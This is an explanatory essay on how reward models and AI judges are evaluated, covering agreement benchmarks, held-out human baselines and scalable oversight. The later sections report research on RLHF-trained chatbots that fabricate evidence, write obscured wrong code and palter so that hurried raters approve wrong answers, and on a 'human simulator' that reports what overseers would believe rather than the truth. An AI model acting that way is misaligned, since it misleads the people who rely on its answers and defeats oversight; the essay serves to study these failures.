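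The test is also circular, because Chatbot Arena votes served as both the predictor and the outcome. If voters liked confident mistakes, a reward model that shared their taste would score well on the benchmark and train a chatbot that voters liked. The correlation of 0.77 would then show that the benchmark predicts popularity, but not that the chatbot's answers were correct. Frick and colleagues partly checked for this by adjusting the final ratings for style. The correlations with agreement fell slightly, while those with accuracy on verifiable answers did not change. This suggests that style had only a small effect, but the adjustment couldn't correct for misconceptions that voters shared.

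Malik and colleagues largely avoided the problem by using tests with correct answers. Shang and colleagues measured outcomes with a reward model's scores, which may miss some flaws too.

### Why equally accurate reward models train differently

Accuracy counts every wrongly ordered pair equally, but mistakes at the top of the ranking matter most. Suppose two reward models rank four answers:

| Answer | Correct rank | Reward model 1 | Reward model 2 |
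|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Good | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Poor | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Terrible | 4 | 2 | 1 |

Each reward model orders three of the six pairs correctly, so both have an accuracy of 50%. But a developer who keeps the highest-scoring answer gets the excellent one with reward model 1 and the terrible one with reward model 2.

The size of the differences between rewards also matters in full training, which changes a chatbot gradually. In a simplified model, the chatbot's tendency to give an answer grows at the rate

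p × (r − average reward),

where p is the answer's current probability and r is its reward. Take two equally likely answers. If the better one has a reward of 0.9 and the other 0.1, the rate for the better one is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. If the rewards are 0.51 and 0.49, the rate is 0.005, which is 40 times slower. Best-of-n would select the same answer in both cases, because it uses only the order. Multiplying every reward by 40 would help here, but not if the rewards are already far apart for answers the chatbot rarely gives and close together for its usual ones.

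Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved that training is slow whenever a reward model gives similar rewards to the chatbot's likely answers, however accurately it ranks them. They then trained a chatbot with five ordinary reward models and a sixth built to rank every pair correctly while keeping the rewards close together. The perfectly accurate model improved the chatbot more slowly than ordinary models that correctly ranked 59% to 66% of pairs of the chatbot's own answers.

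After one pass through the training prompts, the chatbot's improvement had a correlation of 0.83 with the spread of rewards and −0.28 with accuracy on the chatbot's own answers. The second correlation was negative partly because the researchers had deliberately designed the most accurate reward model to improve the chatbot slowly. A measure combining spread and accuracy had the strongest correlation, at 0.94. Accuracy matters more as training continues, because the gains from an inaccurate reward model level off sooner and may reverse.

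The spread of a reward model's scores depends on which answers a chatbot tends to give, so the same reward model can suit one chatbot and not another. Razin and colleagues found this with four public reward models. This dependence may partly explain why Tulu learned little from reward models built on a different model.

Some reward model errors can speed up training. Suppose half of a chatbot's answers are mediocre (0.8), 1% are excellent (1.0) and the rest are bad (−1.0). The average reward is −0.08, so the growth rate is 0.44 for the mediocre answers and about 0.01 for the excellent ones. The chatbot may settle on mediocre answers for a long time. Shang and colleagues proved that a reward model can avoid this delay by giving the mediocre answers a very low reward, which a benchmark would count as an error. An accuracy measure that ignored errors unlikely to do harm usually predicted training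 results better than ordinary accuracy, but its correlations with those results were below 0.4.

### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

Suppose a user writes that they froze during a presentation. One answer consoles them and lists advice in bullet points, the other lectures them about anxiety, and raters prefer the consoling one. A reward model that scores the consoling answer higher because of its bullet points agrees with the raters, but in training it would also reward a cold answer with bullet points.

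This example comes from *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which studied reward models that write out their reasons before choosing. Two of them, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, had accuracies within 0.6 percentage points of each other on three benchmarks. The researchers used each to train the same chatbot. Rewards rose in both cases, but the chatbot's test results improved with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B. When RRM-32B chose the right answer, its reasons were unsound 37% to 62% of the time, depending on the benchmark, compared with 20% to 40% for Qwen3-14B.

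Across all the reward models Lai and colleagues used for training, accuracy correlated with the chatbot's results at only 0.22 to 0.38, while the share of items with both a right verdict and sound reasons correlated at 0.92 to 0.96. One failed run accounts for much of this difference. In the other six runs, the correlations were 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy alone and 0.81 to 0.92 for right verdicts with sound reasons. Still, a developer would especially want a benchmark that predicts a collapse, and accuracy did not predict this one. Another AI model, Gemini 3 Pro, largely set the standard for sound reasons, since it wrote the reference explanations and checked whether the reward models' reasons matched them.

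In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) split human raters' written reasons into separate points and measured how many of them each of 19 AI models also made. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini chose the answer raters preferred about equally often, but o3-mini's score for matching the human reasons was almost 50% lower. In one case, a user had asked for short advertisements for something called Tips, and both models chose the right answer. o3's reasons included that the other answer was too long and didn't mention the name, while o3-mini's explanation listed emojis and clear labels as strengths and included none of the raters' four points.

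Training a reward model on verdicts alone made its reasons worse. It gave 21% of the points that humans made, down from 25% before training. Training on both verdicts and reasons raised the share to 37%. Wang and colleagues then trained a chatbot with each kind of reward model. On creative writing, the chatbot scored 69% with the reward model trained on both and 62% with the one trained on verdicts alone. On hard prompts, the scores were 21% and 19%, a difference that could be due to chance.

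The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of better reasons, because the reward model trained on reasons was also more accurate on two benchmarks. Written reasons may also differ from what produced the verdict, so a reward model could learn to give better explanations while still relying on bullet points to judge responses.

### Agreement as a first filter

Agreement benchmarks are still useful because they are quick to run. RewardBench 2 takes about eight minutes for a reward model with 8 billion parameters, whereas a real test requires training and evaluating a chatbot. The benchmark would have ruled out the reward model that reduced Tulu's average from 54.1 to 38.0. Malik and colleagues say a good benchmark score is necessary for successful training but does not guarantee it. They advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own chatbot, instead of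 using the reward model itself.

Developers can also use the same benchmark to predict training results better by giving more weight to a reward model's weakest subjects. When Frick and colleagues did this, the correlation between accuracy and final ratings rose to 0.80. They suggest that a chatbot in training can exploit a weakness in any subject, and that an average may hide it.

A general benchmark is less helpful when a reward model has to enforce a company's own rules, such as which requests to refuse. Gehrmann (2025) argues in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* that such reward models aren't really comparable with one another, so a single public ranking may be of little use. A company could instead use a benchmark to discard the weakest candidates, train its own chatbot briefly with several of the others, and compare the results on tasks with checkable answers. It would need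 to repeat these checks during training, since a reward model that improves the chatbot at first can make it worse later.

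## Are AI judges that outscore human raters better judges?

An AI judge can match a panel's majority label more often than the raters match one another without being a better judge than they are. Researchers sometimes conclude from such a result that the judge has reached or passed human level. The usual comparison is unfair to the raters because it scores the judge against a combined label but each rater against other individuals. Even in a fair comparison, a judge can outscore the raters by predicting the panel's verdicts well, including its mistakes.

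### Why the usual comparison favours the judge

*Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* (2026) lists results from a benchmark on American legal research. The AI judge looks more reliable than an attorney because it had a kappa of 0.71 to 0.73 with the majority of three attorneys, while the attorneys had a kappa of 0.64 with one another.

But a majority of three contains less random error than one attorney's verdict, so it is easier to match. Suppose the two possible labels are equally common, and each attorney has a 90% chance of giving the verdict that most attorneys would give, independently of the others. Two attorneys then agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of items, which is a kappa of 0.64. The majority of three gives the usual verdict 97.2% of the time, so a fourth attorney would agree with it on

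0.9 × 0.972 + 0.1 × 0.028 ≈ 87.8%

of items, a kappa of 0.76. On these assumptions, the judge is slightly worse than another attorney at matching the panel.

Other assumptions give a different answer. If attorneys were unanimous on 64% of items and voted at random, with even odds, on the rest, two of them would again agree 82% of the time, but a fourth attorney would also match the majority only 82% of the time. Both patterns give a kappa of 0.64, so researchers need the individual votes to find out how well another attorney would do.

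### The held-out human baseline

He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, used individual raters' scores for three published software engineering benchmarks. To get a held-out human baseline, they compared each rater's scores with the median of the other raters' scores and calculated a single Krippendorff's alpha from all the comparisons. They then compared this baseline with the alpha between the AI judge and the panel's median.

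The benchmarks contain 1,163 summaries of computer code with three raters each, 400 commit messages (programmers' notes on a change to the code) with six raters each, and 124 code snippets that nine computer science students rated for readability. For each benchmark, He and colleagues took the judge that had done best in the original study. The table gives alphas for some of the qualities that people rated:

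| | Raters with one another | Held-out rater with the rest | Judge with the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of Java code: content | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| Summaries of Python code: content | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Commit messages: what changed | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| Commit messages: why it changed | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Readability | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.28 |

In the last two rows, the judge's score is higher than the raters' agreement with one another but lower than the held-out baseline. The judges scored below that baseline in all nine comparisons that He and colleagues made, although the gap for readability could be due to chance and the gap for why the code changed was only 0.03. The researchers who created the commit-message benchmark had concluded that GPT-4 performed about as well as human evaluators, because its correlation with the panel's average was close to the correlation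 between two people.

Newer judges did not consistently do better. He and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and two methods that combine several AI verdicts. None of the five beat the original judges in more than four of the nine comparisons. The three newer models scored 0.60 to 0.64 on why the code changed, well below GPT-4's 0.75. Their prompts, which earlier researchers had selected for other models, may have held them back. One combined method, CodeVisionary, beat the baseline for readability, by 0.52 to 0.40. That lead became statistically significant when He and colleagues scored CodeVisionary and the held-out student against the same eight students.

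These results show that most of the judges resembled the panel less than another rater would have, but not that they were worse at assessing code. A judge would have lost points for noticing an error that every rater had missed in a summary.

### Contested items and a human in the judge's place

AI judges often seem most impressive on contested items, but choosing items because the raters disagreed lowers those raters' agreement scores. On yes/no items where two raters disagree, their agreement with each other is 0% by definition. Any other judge, even a coin toss, must side with one of them on each item, so its agreement with the two raters averages 50% and it appears to beat them both.

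GPT-4-turbo had a large lead of this kind on 91 code summaries for which all three raters gave different content scores. Its alpha with the panel was 0.45 for Java and 0.41 for Python. The held-out baseline was close to zero, and GPT-4-turbo exceeded it by 0.43 in both languages.

He and colleagues tested whether selection could produce such a lead by having each human rater take a turn as the judge. A summary counted as contested if the other two raters disagreed about it. The human judge led the baseline by 0.48 for Java and 0.39 for Python, so an ordinary rater also appeared superhuman by this measure. GPT-4-turbo had smaller leads of 0.26 and 0.30 on the same summaries and against the same two raters.

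On the 200 commit messages whose explanations of why the code changed were most contested, GPT-4's alpha with the panel was 0.63, compared with 0.40 among the raters. Replacing the 0.40 with the held-out baseline of 0.57 removed most of GPT-4's lead. There were enough raters for a different control, so He et al. then used three to identify the contested messages and the other three to score both GPT-4 and the held-out humans. This left GPT-4 with a lead of only 0.03.

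### Accurate judges and good imitators

If a judge did beat a held-out rater on a fair sample of items, it might be more accurate than the raters, or it might just be better at predicting them. Consider the attorneys again, each of whom gives the usual verdict 90% of the time. The table shows how often three kinds of judge would match the majority of three attorneys, depending on whether the usual verdict is always right or is wrong on 20% of items:

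| | Usual verdict always right | Usual verdict wrong on 20% of items |
|---|---|---|
| A fourth attorney | 88% | 88% |
| A judge that always gives the usual verdict | 97% | 97% |
| A judge that is always right | 97% | 78% |

A score of 97% could therefore come from a perfect judge or from one that repeats every mistake attorneys share. If attorneys share mistakes, the perfect judge scores below the human baseline. Dorner and colleagues described the same kind of reversal in rankings of AI systems.

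He and colleagues also propose a summary score, Human-Ceiling Agreement, on which 0 means no closer to the raters than random scoring and 1 means as close as the raters are to one another:

Σ w(R − J) / Σ w(R − H)

For each item, J is the average distance between the judge's score and the raters' scores, H is the average distance between two raters' scores, and R is the expected distance between a random score and the raters' scores. The weight w equals R − H, or zero if that is negative, so items the raters agree on count most.

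Suppose three raters give an answer 4, 4 and 3 on a five-point scale. The average gap between pairs of raters, H, is 0.67. If all five scores are equally common, the average gap between a randomly drawn score and the raters' scores, R, is 1.33. A judge that gives the answer 4 has an average gap from the raters, J, of 0.33, so its score is (R − J) / (R − H) = 1.00 / 0.67 = 1.5. It beats the human reference by choosing the raters' most common score. He and colleagues caution that a score above 1 means closeness to the consensus and does not necessarily mean better judgment. CodeVisionary scored 1.13 on readability.

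### Judge's Verdict

*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) tried to identify AI judges that mark answers as a member of a human panel would. Three experts compared each of 1,994 AI-written answers with a correct reference answer and marked it as wrong, partly right or right. Fifty-four models did the same. A model first needed a correlation of at least 0.80 with the experts' average mark, which 36 achieved. The researchers then averaged each model's kappa with the individual experts and compared this average with the experts' agreement with one another.

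This is fairer than scoring the model against a combined label and the experts against individuals. The researchers called 23 models "human-like" because their agreement with the experts was within one standard deviation of the human average, and another four "super-consistent" because they scored above that range. But the standard deviation came from only three pairs of experts, and the margins were small. The experts' average kappa with one another was 0.801, while those four models had kappas from 0.804 to 0.813.

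Comparing individuals with individuals still favours a judge that always sides with the majority, as Zheng and colleagues' example of votes for A, A and B showed. Han and colleagues acknowledge that super-consistent models may be more reliable than people or may be ignoring subtleties that cause legitimate disagreement, and that their benchmark can't distinguish between the two. Llama 3 70B was super-consistent, while a version of GPT-5, a much stronger model generally, had a kappa of 0.720 and failed the benchmark. GPT-5 may be a poor judge, or its disagreements with the experts may have been justified.

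A pass therefore supports the claim that the model's marks would look much like another expert's on this kind of task, but it doesn't show that the model marks more accurately.

### The alternative annotator test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test for researchers who have a few human raters, need more labels, and are deciding whether to recruit another person or use an AI model. The test leaves out one rater at a time and checks, for each item, whether the AI or the left-out rater matches more of the remaining raters. A tie counts as a success for both. The AI also gets an allowance, ε, because it is cheaper.

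Suppose the left-out rater does better on 20 of 100 items, the AI does better on 12, and they tie on 68. The rater is at least as good as the AI on 88% of items, and the AI is at least as good as the rater on 80%, so the AI falls short by 8 points. With an allowance of 20 points, the AI wins against this rater, because 8 is significantly smaller than 20. With an allowance of 10 points it doesn't win, because the difference between 8 and 10 could easily be due to chance. The AI passes the test if it wins against at least half of the raters, after a correction for making several comparisons.

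Calderon and colleagues recommend an allowance of 20 points for experts, 15 for trained raters and 10 for crowdworkers, since experts cost the most. The test is therefore most lenient when the AI is compared with the best raters. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, describes the 20-point setting as the stricter one, although it makes the test easier for the AI to pass.

With the recommended allowances and a suitable prompt, at least one of six AI models passed on nine of ten data sets. The exception was MT-Bench, where Zheng and colleagues had found that GPT-4 matched human preferences about as well as people did. When Calderon and colleagues reduced the allowance to less than 5 points, the four models they examined failed on every data set but one. With no allowance, a model exactly as good as a human rater would usually fail too, so these failures don't show that the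 models were worse than people. A pass at the recommended settings means the model is a good enough substitute for another rater, given what it saves.

The test can also reward a judge that barely distinguishes between good and bad work. The majority of experts gave 89% of the SummEval summaries the top score for factual consistency. A judge that always gave the top score would tie so often that it would pass. Mistral 7B passed on consistency, although its scores for the summaries correlated at only 0.12 with the experts'. It also gave the top score unusually often. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving more weight to items with rare labels.

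They also prove that, for categorical labels, the judge that scores best is one that copies the majority vote. Such a judge ties with a left-out rater who voted with the majority, and it matches at least as many of the other raters as a left-out rater who dissented. It never loses on an item, even when the majority is wrong. If most of a panel accepted 17 × 24 = 398, a judge that gave the correct product, 408, would lose to a rater who made the same mistake as the others.

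For this reason, Calderon and colleagues recommend using experts where possible and reporting how well they agree with each other. Agreement can be low even among experts. On a set of Swiss law exams listed in *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges*, an AI judge passed the test against three experts whose weighted kappa was only 0.49.

### Translation metrics that outrank people

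Machine translation researchers have scored human raters and automatic metrics against the same standard, and the metrics often score higher. Proietti, Perrella and Navigli (2025), in *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?*, used seven test sets that several groups of raters had evaluated. They treated one group's detailed error marks as correct, then ranked the other groups and the metrics by how well each reproduced those marks. No rater contributed to both the standard and a group ranked against it, so overlap did not inflate the human scores.

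One measure was how often an evaluator put two translations of the same passage in the right order, accounting for ties. On English-to-German translations from 2020, taken from Freitag and colleagues' study of professional translators, the best human group scored 58.9% and a metric called BLEURT-20 scored 51.7%. On a 2023 test set for the same languages, the best human group scored 58.4% and MetricX-23-QE, a metric that doesn't use a human translation for comparison, scored 62.5%. On English-to-Spanish translations from 2024, the only human group scored 63.8% and a newer version of MetricX scored 69.2%. People did better at ranking whole translation systems, but often shared the top places with metrics.

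Proietti and colleagues call it premature to claim that metrics have reached human parity. The measure for individual translations favours evaluators that give finely graded scores, while people give coarse ones. Some of the human ratings also seem to have been poor. On the 2023 English-to-German set, which had only 145 passages, most human groups ranked no higher than BLEU, an old metric that measures only surface similarity between texts.

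The tests may also have been too easy. A program that assessed only the fluency of translations ranked equal to a group of human raters at comparing translation systems, and above them at comparing individual translations. Since it did this without checking meaning, the translations probably differed mostly in style. Human raters might lead again on a test with more errors of meaning.

Metrics can also learn the habits of the raters who set the standard. Proietti and colleagues cite one that reached exceptionally high agreement after its developers explicitly tuned it to match those raters. A new human evaluator, especially one using a different marking scheme, has no such training. When a metric outranks that evaluator, it may judge translations better, or it may only be better at predicting how these raters mark.

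### Comparisons with known answers

Showing that an AI judges better than people requires a standard that doesn't depend on their votes. Calderon and colleagues adapt their test for this purpose by scoring against the correct answer instead of the remaining raters' answers and setting the allowance to zero. An AI that passes this version is significantly more accurate than at least half of the human raters.

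Counting how many people an AI outscores can give a different answer from comparing its score with their average. Suppose an AI scores 70 on an exam and three people score 80, 80 and 20. The AI beats the human average of 60 but outscores only one of the three people.

AI models beat people on some tests with known answers. Calderon and colleagues cite Schubert and colleagues (2023), in which language models answered 85.0% of questions on a neurology exam correctly, compared with a human average of 73.8%. They also cite Luo and colleagues (2024), in which language models correctly predicted the results of experiments 81.4% of the time, compared with 63.4% for neuroscientists.

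Neither result shows that the models would beat a majority vote. With two options per question and independent errors, a majority of eleven people who were each right 63.4% of the time would be right about 82% of the time, slightly more often than the models. Voting would help less if people shared misconceptions, so the comparison requires counting a real panel's votes. These studies also tested whether models could answer questions, which is a related but different skill from judging other people's answers.

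### Re-checking only the disagreements

Reviewing the items where a judge disagrees with the gold labels can uncover wrong labels, as it did in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, but it misses the errors they share. The judge's score after such a review is therefore too high.

Take 1,000 yes/no items on which 80% of the labels are right. An AI judge is also right 80% of the time, and its errors are independent of the label errors:

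| | Label right | Label wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Judge right | 640 | 160 |
| Judge wrong | 160 | 40 |

The judge matches 640 + 40 = 680 labels, so its agreement score is 68%. An expert reviews the 320 disagreements and corrects 160 labels, which raises the judge's score to 84%. The judge is right only 80% of the time, but its score is higher because the expert did not check the 40 items on which it made the same mistake as the raters. A review like this can only raise the judge's score, since every corrected label turns a mismatch into a match.

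The corrected labels also put other raters at a disadvantage. Suppose a human rater is also right 80% of the time, with errors independent of the judge's and the original labels'. The rater would have scored 68% before the review, the same as the judge. Afterwards the rater scores about 78%, 6 points below the judge, even though the two are equally accurate. This is because the judge made the same errors as the 40 labels that are still wrong, while the rater usually gets those items right and is marked wrong for it.

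The researchers could correct the estimate by also reviewing a random sample of the matches. About 6% of the 680 matches are wrong, so a sample of 100 would typically reveal six cases where the judge and the label are both wrong, and the researchers could subtract the corresponding share from the judge's score. To compare the judge with a person, they should also review that person's disagreements with the labels.

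Zheng and colleagues' follow-up on MT-Bench was one-sided because raters saw GPT-4's reasoning only when they disagreed with it. Some raters who were willing to change their votes had probably made mistakes, but others may have given in to a persuasive argument. Reviewers are harder to sway when they don't know which verdict came from the AI.

### Questions that the judge cannot answer

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) hand-corrected the wrong reference answers they found in MT-Bench before testing AI judges. They also built a new benchmark of 160 maths and reasoning questions about business and finance, with reference answers written by experts. Human raters then marked AI models' answers as correct or incorrect.

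AI judges matched human verdicts much more often on questions they could answer themselves. This is a serious limitation because a judge that makes a mistake when answering a question is likely to accept the same mistake from another model. An overall agreement score can hide this weakness. For example, a judge that can answer 80% of the questions might match the experts on 95% of those but on only 55% of the rest, which is little better than chance. Its overall agreement would still be 87%.

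Such questions can be hard for people too. The *No Free Labels* data include answers that raters marked "not sure", such as one about the yields of two bonds. If a panel of people had to guess on these items, they could easily agree with an AI judge that was guessing the same way.

In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), three AI models scored 70 to 74 points on the multiple-choice part of a legal exam for members of the Polish body that hears public procurement appeals. The examiners expected more than 90%. When an AI model graded the written work, its marks differed substantially from the examiners'. The AI judge would have been a poor substitute for the experts in this case, though one exam can't establish that weak legal knowledge caused the poor grading.

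The models in *Judge's Verdict* all had a correct reference answer, which makes judging easier because a model can compare two texts without solving the problem. Their kappas of around 0.8 are therefore good evidence that they can check answers against a reference, but weak evidence of how they would judge the same answers without one.

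## Evaluating work that raters cannot check

Researchers calculate agreement scores on work that people can judge at least fairly well. Developers also want AI judges for work that people can't judge, such as a plan too complicated for anyone to follow. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) uses a thought experiment to show why a judge that succeeds on the first kind of work may not succeed on the second.

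### A truth-reporter and a rater-predictor

An AI system guards a diamond in a building full of cameras, locks and other machinery. It predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and people judge which predicted videos look good. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One of them might replace the diamond with a fake, and people would approve the video because the fake looks the same on camera.

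To predict that video, the system probably had to work out that the real diamond would be gone. The developers therefore add a component that draws on the system's internal information to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train it on the answers people gave after watching videos. Christiano and colleagues describe two components that could result:

- A truth-reporter (their term is "direct translator") puts the system's own information into words. If the system keeps track of what is at every position in space, the truth-reporter finds the diamond's position and reports whether it is inside the building.
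- A rater-predictor ("human simulator") works out what a person would believe after seeing the video, and gives that as its answer.

Suppose the developers compare both with majority labels on three sets of 1,000 videos. People judge every video in the first set correctly, but fake diamonds fool them on 50 videos in the second and 400 in the third:

| Videos that fool the raters | Truth-reporter's agreement | Rater-predictor's agreement | Truth-reporter's accuracy | Rater-predictor's accuracy |
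|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 50 | 95% | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| 400 | 60% | 100% | 100% | 60% |

A test containing only videos that people judge correctly can't distinguish the two components. If harder videos are included, the rater-predictor scores higher, which is an extreme case of the reversed rankings that shared errors can produce. More raters wouldn't help, because the fake would fool all of them.

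Training has the same bias, since every mistaken label favours the rater-predictor. If the labels contain no mistakes, both components fit them perfectly, and Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious which one training would find. One reason for optimism is that the system already understands the situation, so putting that understanding into words may be the most natural way to answer. But if the system represents the world very differently from people, imitating a person could be simpler than translating that understanding.

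Christiano and colleagues wanted training methods that work even in the worst case, so they rejected any method for which they found one plausible counterexample. Their argument doesn't show how often real training would produce a rater-predictor. The answer is clearer for reward models, which are usually trained to predict which answers raters chose, so a perfect rater-predictor would be a complete success by that standard.

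### Wrong answers that hurried raters approved

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training a chatbot to please raters makes its mistakes harder to notice. The researchers knew the correct answers to the tasks but gave the raters little time to work them out.

In the reading task, 35 raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes per question to decide which of two answers was right. They saw a passage of several thousand words and a chatbot's argument for one of the answers. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a problem. They could run the program and write their own tests. Raters earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an answer came from before or after the training.

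The researchers trained one reading chatbot with a reward model based on people's verdicts on similar arguments, and another with a reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark, because a pilot study had found that raters relied on a few simple tests. The raters' verdicts changed as follows:

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | Programming |
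|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers approved, before training | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong answers approved, after training | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |
| All verdicts that were mistaken, before | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| All verdicts that were mistaken, after | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |

Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the chatbots' accuracy barely changed. A developer who watched only the approval rate would have seen steady improvement.

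At these rates, a majority vote would catch more wrong answers than a single rater before training with the task-specific reward, but fewer afterward. Suppose five raters judge each wrong answer independently, with the same chance of approving it. Training raises that chance from 41.0% to 65.1%, which would raise the share of wrong answers the majority approves from 33% to 77%.

In the reading task, the trained chatbots made up more convincing evidence, including false statistics, and contradicted themselves less. In the programming task, the trained chatbot's wrong programs were harder to read, so raters depended more on their own tests. Some wrong programs passed all of those tests. Raters spent slightly longer on the trained chatbot's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so laziness doesn't explain the errors they missed. Wen and colleagues also trained chatbots on correctness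 itself. Those chatbots became more accurate, and their mistakes misled people far less often.

### Problems with the experiment

Later work casts doubt on whether ordinary training caused these effects. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code for the reading task. During training, the chatbot received only the beginning of each story, which in about 86% to 88% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models received none of the story. The chatbot therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, and the reward models could assess only how plausible an argument sounded. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the chatbot chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

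They then repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward, giving both the chatbot and the reward model the full story. They also used a newer chatbot, Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward rose with it. When they kept the newer chatbot but shortened the stories again, accuracy stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing, so most of the improvement came from access to the full story.

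Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human study. They found less severe issues in the programming task, where training truncated roughly a third of the problem descriptions. They accept that optimising for human approval can create incentives to mislead people, but think the original experiment greatly exaggerates how much this happens in normal training.

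According to the first author of the original study, the reward model's limited information reflected earlier research in which human judges also couldn't read the whole story, but those judges had other help. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about training on tasks where the reward model can check the answer. It may be more relevant to tasks where the reward model can't, because a reward model without the story is much like a rater who sees a strategy but can't tell whether it will work. However, the chatbot in the experiment usually had no way to find the right answer, whereas a more capable system might have found it and still received a higher reward for a convincing wrong one.

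*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF, the share of answers with the highest satisfaction rating rose by 48%, to more than 80%. In a benchmark called Marketplace, four kinds of misleading language also became more common: empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims and paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression. Paltering is especially hard for raters to catch because each statement, checked separately, is true.

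### Proofs that a computer can check

A computer can completely check some work that people can't follow. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 statement about how sharply waves can focus, and OpenAI published the result in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. According to Yang Liang (2026), writing for the Chinese news site DoNews, OpenAI obtained the proof on 18 October and had a version in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, the next day.

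Lean is a programming language in which every step of a proof must follow from definitions, axioms or earlier steps by fixed rules. If one step doesn't follow, Lean rejects the proof, however many people find the argument convincing. Checking the local smoothing proof therefore didn't require a majority of people to agree that it was correct.

A formal check can overrule even an expert's impression of a proof. On 6 October OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find approximate solutions to certain problems. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes the first reaction of Dana Moshkovitz, a computer scientist who had spent years working towards a proof. Moshkovitz found the text unclear and said it read "like something written by someone who's on psychedelics". But the proof had a Lean certificate. A panel of experts comparing it with a clear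 but subtly mistaken proof might well have preferred the mistaken one.

Lean checks a proof of the statement written in its language, which may differ from the statement people care about. Suppose a developer wants a proof that a program sorts any list of numbers, but the formal statement requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this. A person has to notice that the statement should also require the output to contain the same numbers as the input. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) recommends running some tests on AI-written Lean code before relying on it. Checking a statement and its definitions is usually much less work than checking the proof, but it still requires human judgement.

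Even in mathematics, many results have no such certificate. By Xena's count, about 45% of the 722 papers in OpenAI's October release came with Lean code. OpenAI has retracted three of the others because of a sign error. A Lean check also doesn't show whether a theorem is important or a proof is illuminating. OpenAI called its later manuscripts "raw research data" and asked outside experts to organise groups to study them. Yang reports that the mathematics and computer science results had Lean proofs, but that a physics result announced with them went to experts for review.

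### Strategy, advice and research judgement

No software can verify a business strategy, advice about whether to leave a job, or a decision about which experiment to run next in the way that Lean can verify a proof. Parts of such work may be checkable, such as the arithmetic in a budget, but a plan can be wrong even when its arithmetic is correct.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They note that most evaluations of whether AI can automate AI research use tasks where success is easy to verify, and that AI has made rapid progress on these. In their own tests, leading AI agents carried out open-ended research and wrote papers, which expert reviewers unambiguously rejected.

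The gap has at least two possible explanations. AI may really be worse at open-ended work, partly because developers can train it on millions of automatically checked problems but have no comparable source of correct feedback on research judgement. Or reviewers may sometimes fail to recognise good work, as a reader might with a correct but unclear proof. The second explanation is unlikely when a paper has obvious faults, but it will become harder to rule out as the papers improve, because the measurement depends on the reviewers.

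The same difficulty affects AI judges. A developer can test a judge of proofs against the proof checker Lean, but needs a substitute for Lean to test a judge of research proposals. Researchers have proposed several substitutes.

### Help from AI critics

One alternative is to give raters an AI critic that lists possible errors in a piece of work. The rater checks each one and then gives a verdict. This helps when errors are easier to confirm than to find. A rater might not notice that a 60-page business plan counts the same customers twice, but could confirm it in a minute after the critic points to the two pages.

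In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained AI critics to find mistakes in computer code. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred the AI critiques to human ones 63% of the time, and the critics caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did. But the critics also invented bugs. People working with a critic reported fewer invented bugs than the critic alone and caught about as many real ones.

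A critic's invented errors can mislead raters who cannot check them. In a hypothetical set of 100 programs, 20 are faulty, and a critic flags 18 of them along with 16 of the 80 sound ones. A rater who can check each complaint rejects only the 18 faulty programs, while a rater who trusts the critic rejects 34, nearly half of them wrongly. With code, the rater can run a test. But if a critic objects that a competitor will respond to a business plan by cutting prices, the rater has to decide whether that is likely, and the critic was supposed to make that sort of judgement easier.

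McAleese and colleagues trained their critic partly on people's ratings of critiques, so it could earn a reward for an objection that merely sounded right. Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that researchers had rarely tested such assistance for raters on subtle, misleading errors, the errors raters most need help with.

### Debate between models

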